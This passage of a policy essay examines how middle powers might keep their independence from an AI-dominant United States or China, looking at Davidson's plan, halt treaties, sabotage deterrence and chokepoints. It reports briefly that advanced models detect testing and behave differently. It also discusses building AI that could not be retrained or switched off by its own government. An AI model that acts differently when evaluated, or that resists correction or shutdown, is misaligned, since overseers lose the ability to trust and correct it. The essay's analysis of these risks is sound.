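Leicht doubts that middle powers can avoid choosing between the United States and China for long. They control none of the computing power or advanced models they need, so their freedom depends on what the two leaders decide to do. Leicht describes three possibilities:

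1. Both powers lock away their best models for military reasons. Middle powers then need a patron, and must be useful to it and able to keep its secrets.
2. Both sell AI widely, much as oil exporters sell oil. A country with enough income can then buy from either.
3. The United States restricts its models while China sells cheaply. A country must then choose between paying heavily for the best models and settling for cheaper ones, which may later prove inadequate.

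Events in 2026 came closest to the third possibility. But Washington lifted its order after less than three weeks, and Chinese open-weight models remain close behind the best American ones, so few countries have had to make the choice yet. They might have to if the gap widened or China stopped releasing its models. Leicht thinks serious misuse could push China to do that.

Brookings agrees that no middle power can match the two leaders, but thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea could together keep enough capacity to bargain. It wants them to concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may reject a Chinese system whatever its price. It also wants their governments to commit to buying from one another's companies. EU public bodies spend about 2 trillion euros a year on procurement, 200 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories.

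These purchases are the most practical part of the plan, because governments have already budgeted for them. The rest is harder to finance. Brookings estimates that the effort would take several hundred billion dollars and that existing European and national sources can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Europe's record with joint projects is also mixed. Airbus succeeded with firm orders and a single company responsible for delivery, while Gaia-X, a project for a European cloud, spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American providers.

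Other writers think that much of the spending on sovereign AI is wasted. Liu calls complete self-reliance an illusion and prefers small coalitions in which each country supplies what it does best. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more recent argument by Leicht that the urge for sovereignty leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". Even Brookings concedes that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

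That objection is convincing against national versions of ChatGPT. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. That is impressive for a country of its size, but its models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. The objection is much weaker against spending on computing centres and engineers, because without them a country cannot use even the models it gets for free.

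### What middle powers have enacted

Middle powers have written many rules on AI, which cost less than data centres. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They looked for four kinds of provision on general-purpose AI: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

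- Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions of at least three kinds and eleven had all four, but only five had more than one provision of every kind.
- Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.
- Prohibitions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do.
- Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

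The 22 per cent figure makes some countries look weaker than they are, because one strong law counts for less than a guidance document with many sections. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules.

Britain's lack of a law obliging AI developers to submit their models for testing has already had consequences. Its AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's models before release, but in September 2026 the company reportedly excluded it from testing for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI either.

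The EU can impose such a duty because developers want to sell to its 450 million people. If a country the size of Singapore demanded the same, a developer might not offer the model there.

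## Which strategies could work against an AI-dominant power

On public measures, the AI models that any country can download are only months behind the best American ones. But one power could gain a lead of many years if AI systems took over the work of designing better AI systems, so that each generation built the next one faster. Researchers call this an *intelligence explosion*, and *superintelligence* means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically useful work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that AI coding agents may already have begun such a cycle. They also note the common objection that new ideas still have to get through procurement and production, which could slow the cycle a lot.

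### The inequality with a large AI gap

Conquerors have always needed soldiers to take territory, police to hold it, and workers to run its mines and ports. All of these people cost money, some die, and some refuse orders. If machines can do these jobs, C, the conqueror's losses, may fall from 50 to 10. With V at 100 and R at 20, this would raise the value of seizure from 30 to 70. D would then have to exceed 70, rather than 30, for the strong power to do better by leaving the small state alone.

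The table shows how far the other terms would have to move to compensate. The numbers are invented, as before.

| Case | V | C | R | D | Net gain from seizure | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original starting point | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Machines replace soldiers and police | 100 | **10** | 20 | 20 | 70 | Yes |
| The small state becomes far more useful | 100 | 10 | 20 | **75** | 70 | No |
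| Other states would react far more strongly | 100 | 10 | **75** | 20 | 15 | No |
| The territory is worth much less | **45** | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 | No |
| Some of each | **80** | 10 | **40** | **40** | 30 | No |

In the original example, a guarantee that raised R to 35 protected the small state. Now, even with that guarantee, the strong power would be 35 better off if it invaded.

The other terms would probably change too. R is likely to fall, because other states will hesitate to punish a power that is stronger than all of them together. Once machines can do skilled work, a country that depends on its skilled workers becomes less worth conquering, but also less useful as a trading partner. A chip factory or a lithium mine stays valuable, which raises both D and V. Usefulness protects a small state only if an invasion would destroy what makes it useful. Germany, for example, would probably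 have lost the Alpine tunnels if it had attacked Switzerland.

C might not fall as far as 10, since defenders can use machines too. But a dominant power may not need to invade. If a country's hospitals, banks and army run on a foreign power's AI, threatening to withdraw it may get that power most of what conquest would. The country would then be safe according to the inequality, even though its government could refuse the foreign power very little.

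### Davidson's plan for middle powers

Davidson (2026), in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, offers a plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of the EU. Davidson works at the research organisation Forethought and posted the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. It assumes that American companies build superintelligence first, after which the United States might produce, say, 99 per cent of the world's output. The plan has this sequence:

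1. While the United States still needs allies to stay ahead of China, they give it chips and diplomatic and military support. In return, their companies get the best models on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces get comparable access.
2. If Washington refuses and Beijing is willing to share its models, the allies sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.
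3. The allies use whatever leverage they have left to insist that the United States build superintelligence so that it refuses to help crush other states.

Access to AI might be enough by itself. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the gains, and most of the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs to create value are outside the United States. Davidson suggests that states make access harder to withdraw by building data centres at home with the AI companies, buying large stakes in those companies, and using their models so widely that a cut-off would hurt the companies too.

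The bargaining depends on allies threatening to turn to China, and that threat is hard to believe. It is weakest for Taiwan, which can hardly side with a government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea would lose American protection while living next door to China. Even a successful switch would replace one dominant power with another, whose promises would be no easier to enforce. One reader of an early draft by Davidson also feared that playing both sides would bring chaos at an already dangerous time. Allies could more credibly threaten to buy some Chinese models or stop enforcing American export controls, without changing sides.

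Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose foreign chips make D worth 80 while the United States depends on them, and D falls to 20 once American robots can build the same factories. If seizure is worth 70, the ally is safe in the first period and in danger in the second. This is the commitment problem again, because the chips the ally sells today help build the machines that will make the ally dispensable. Davidson therefore wants governments to press their demands early. But few governments believe early on that superintelligence is coming, and Davidson concedes that convincing them could speed up its development.

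One proposed remedy is a "kill switch" that would let the allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. This would give the United States a reason to keep the deal even after it no longer needed foreign chips. But Washington would have to accept a permanent foreign threat to its most valuable property, and it would have a strong reason to disarm the switches secretly. To carry out the threat, the allies would have to detect any tampering in time and then attack a nuclear power.

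### A promise built into the machine

In the plan's last step, AI would refuse unlawful orders, as human soldiers sometimes do. If military and police AI will not act against a neighbour, C rises again. Davidson argues that the United States might agree to this, since it can still become very rich and has little wish to conquer its allies. But neighbours most need the promise from a government that might want to conquer them, and such a government would be less willing to give it.

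Davidson also raises the most serious objection. A binding promise has to hold even if the American government later tries to retrain the system, switch it off, build a more powerful one, change the law or bomb the data centres. The United States would in effect have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. To verify this, outsiders would have to judge whether the AI could defeat every human and machine that might try to overrule it, which they could not learn by inspecting how engineers trained the system. Davidson compares this judgement to predicting "who would win this civil war".

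Checking the system's behaviour is also hard. According to Rendall and colleagues, the most advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Inspectors in Laos had a simpler task, counting soldiers in a forest, but could not do it because they were not allowed to enter.

A revised version of the plan limits the promise to two years. Davidson hopes that by then progress would again depend on new chips, giving the allies more leverage because they control parts of the supply chain. A temporary promise is easier to accept, but it still has to be unbreakable while it lasts, and it is useful only if the allies' leverage recovers.

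The plan's more modest demands are more practical. Davidson wants allies to ask for the written rules governing the AI systems the American government uses, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. Published rules would not bind a determined president, but replacing them would take time and might give other countries some warning.

### Halting, sabotage, scarce inputs and pooled defence

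Other proposals try to stop the gap from opening, or to give weaker states some means of living with it.

| Strategy | Effect on the inequality | Could a small state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint halt to superintelligence | Keeps C from falling | No |
| Threats to disable a rival's project | Keeps C from falling | Only with strong cyber forces or missiles |
| Control of a scarce input | Raises D | Yes, if it has one |
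| Pooled defence | Raises C and R | No |

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a joint halt and check each other's compliance. Other states might join its executive council later if they had significant power or particular influence over AI development. Most small states would have no say, but they would gain a great deal if the halt lasted.

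*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a treaty that could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population, a threshold the EU and India together would roughly meet. Members would stop selling AI hardware to outsiders and buying AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, all members would jointly impose sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The alternative, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects its ally's sovereignty afterwards.

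Pausing the AI race can be in the superpowers' own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both. In one version of the race, the winner gains everything and a small lead matters a lot (a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1). If the two states are level, each will pause, provided the other does, once it thinks the disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will pause however mild it expects the disaster to be, as long as its rival pauses too. The laggard must think the disaster would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, because racing is its only real chance of catching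 up.

A large gap can therefore make the weaker rival harder to persuade than the stronger one. The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a halt harder to achieve. Most small states are not players because they cannot win the race. They would still suffer the disaster, so they have more reason than the players to want the race stopped.

The best objection to a halt is that it may not last. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could police countries that stayed outside it. This answer holds only while building the most capable AI takes huge numbers of advanced chips. The middle-power version is also vulnerable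 because Washington could offer each member a separate deal to leave.

**Threats to disable a rival's project.** In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research as an activity that would justify an attack. A state would start with lesser measures and escalate if the rival carried on. Data centres are vulnerable because their size and heat make them hard to hide underground.

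Critics at the research institute RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project would use up resources and reveal the state's intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a more serious worry in *Against racing to AGI*. If projects become hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, though they do not rule it out in a crisis.

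This kind of deterrence works for a small state only if another great power is willing to carry it out. It also makes hosting data centres more dangerous, because the buildings meant to guarantee an ally's access to AI would be targets for the other side.

**Control of a scarce input.** ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines ought to give the Netherlands as much leverage as any small state could have. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 talks, in which Washington wanted to stop ASML from selling somewhat older machines to China. The United States could have applied its rules on foreign equipment made with American technology, but for a long time it did not. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason. They mainly wanted to preserve their alliances, and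 many later thought they should have moved faster.

ASML depends on the United States too. Its most advanced machines get their light source from a subsidiary in San Diego, so a Dutch embargo could have ruined the company. Dylan concludes that a scarce input gives leverage only if the stronger power cannot easily replace it, would lose more than the weaker one from a cut-off, and cannot break the weaker state by retaliating. A large AI gap makes these conditions harder to meet, since superintelligence might find a substitute. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* adds that national governments in the EU are responsible for export controls, so Washington can pressure The Hague alone.

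A scarce input may give a state more leverage in an emergency than the Dutch case suggests. The Netherlands was negotiating over a company's sales, while a country that feared for its independence would probably accept much heavier losses.

Middle powers could pool their defences by stockpiling chips together and making sure their software can move between suppliers. Brookings expects that even this would provoke Washington, which might attach conditions to chip licences or use its military ties to discourage countries from taking part. Shared stockpiles and portable software would help a group of countries get through a supply cut-off, but they would not stop an invasion.

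Nuclear weapons might deter an AI-dominant power. If France or Britain promised to defend a smaller ally, and the attacker believed there was only a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear strike that would do it 1,000 units of damage, the promise would add 100 to R, equal to the territory's entire value. Replacing soldiers with machines would not protect the attacker from this threat, because its cities would still be vulnerable.

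Pooled nuclear defence might fail if superintelligence could find submarines or stop missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether it could. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. Nobody can test this beforehand, and a government that fears losing its deterrent may be quicker to use it. If the weapons remain usable, pooled nuclear defence would protect small states from invasion better than any of the other proposals, but it would do little against an economic cut-off.

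### Firms and communities

A firm or a community has no army, and governments do not recognise it as an equal. An AI-dominant power would seldom want to seize it. The more likely dangers are that a company stops serving it or uses its data to replace it.

In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose staff lost their email and access to some of the company's own data. Nayara argued that European sanctions had no force in India and that it had paid for its licences. It moved its email to an Indian provider and petitioned the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

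Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara, an Indian one, because of a European decision, so a firm can be exposed to the laws of every place where its supplier does business. Having another email provider kept Nayara working, and its lawsuit gave Microsoft a reason to reconsider. Nayara also runs one of India's largest refineries, which probably made the Indian authorities care about the outcome. A small firm could line up a second provider and sue, but it would not have Nayara's importance to India. Changing email providers is also much easier than replacing an AI model that no other company can match.

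In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading aloud, and it collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It declined to sell the recordings to an American company and used them to build its own speech-recognition tools. Its data licence is based on the Māori idea of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it, and anyone who wants to use it needs permission and must benefit Māori in return.

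The licence protects only what Te Hiku controls. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including Māori speech. People at Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the speakers. A community can withhold unpublished recordings, which are worth more when the language is rare online. But it has much less to bargain with once a company has enough material from elsewhere or can generate its own.

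Firms and communities can use several of the same strategies as states. A firm can keep a second supplier and practise switching to it, and it can leave a provider or even a country more easily than a state can move away from its neighbours. A community tied to a place and a language cannot leave as easily, but it can join others in the same position and agree on common licence terms, so that a company cannot simply go to the community that asks for the least. Both firms and communities can offer something that depends on their continued cooperation, such as new recordings or expert corrections, and not just a file that a company needs once.

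The law helps both of them only where a court has some power over the supplier. Microsoft wants to keep doing business in India, so an Indian court can put pressure on it. If India became dependent on a single foreign AI power, its courts might hesitate to rule against that power's companies, and Nayara would have no other court to turn to.
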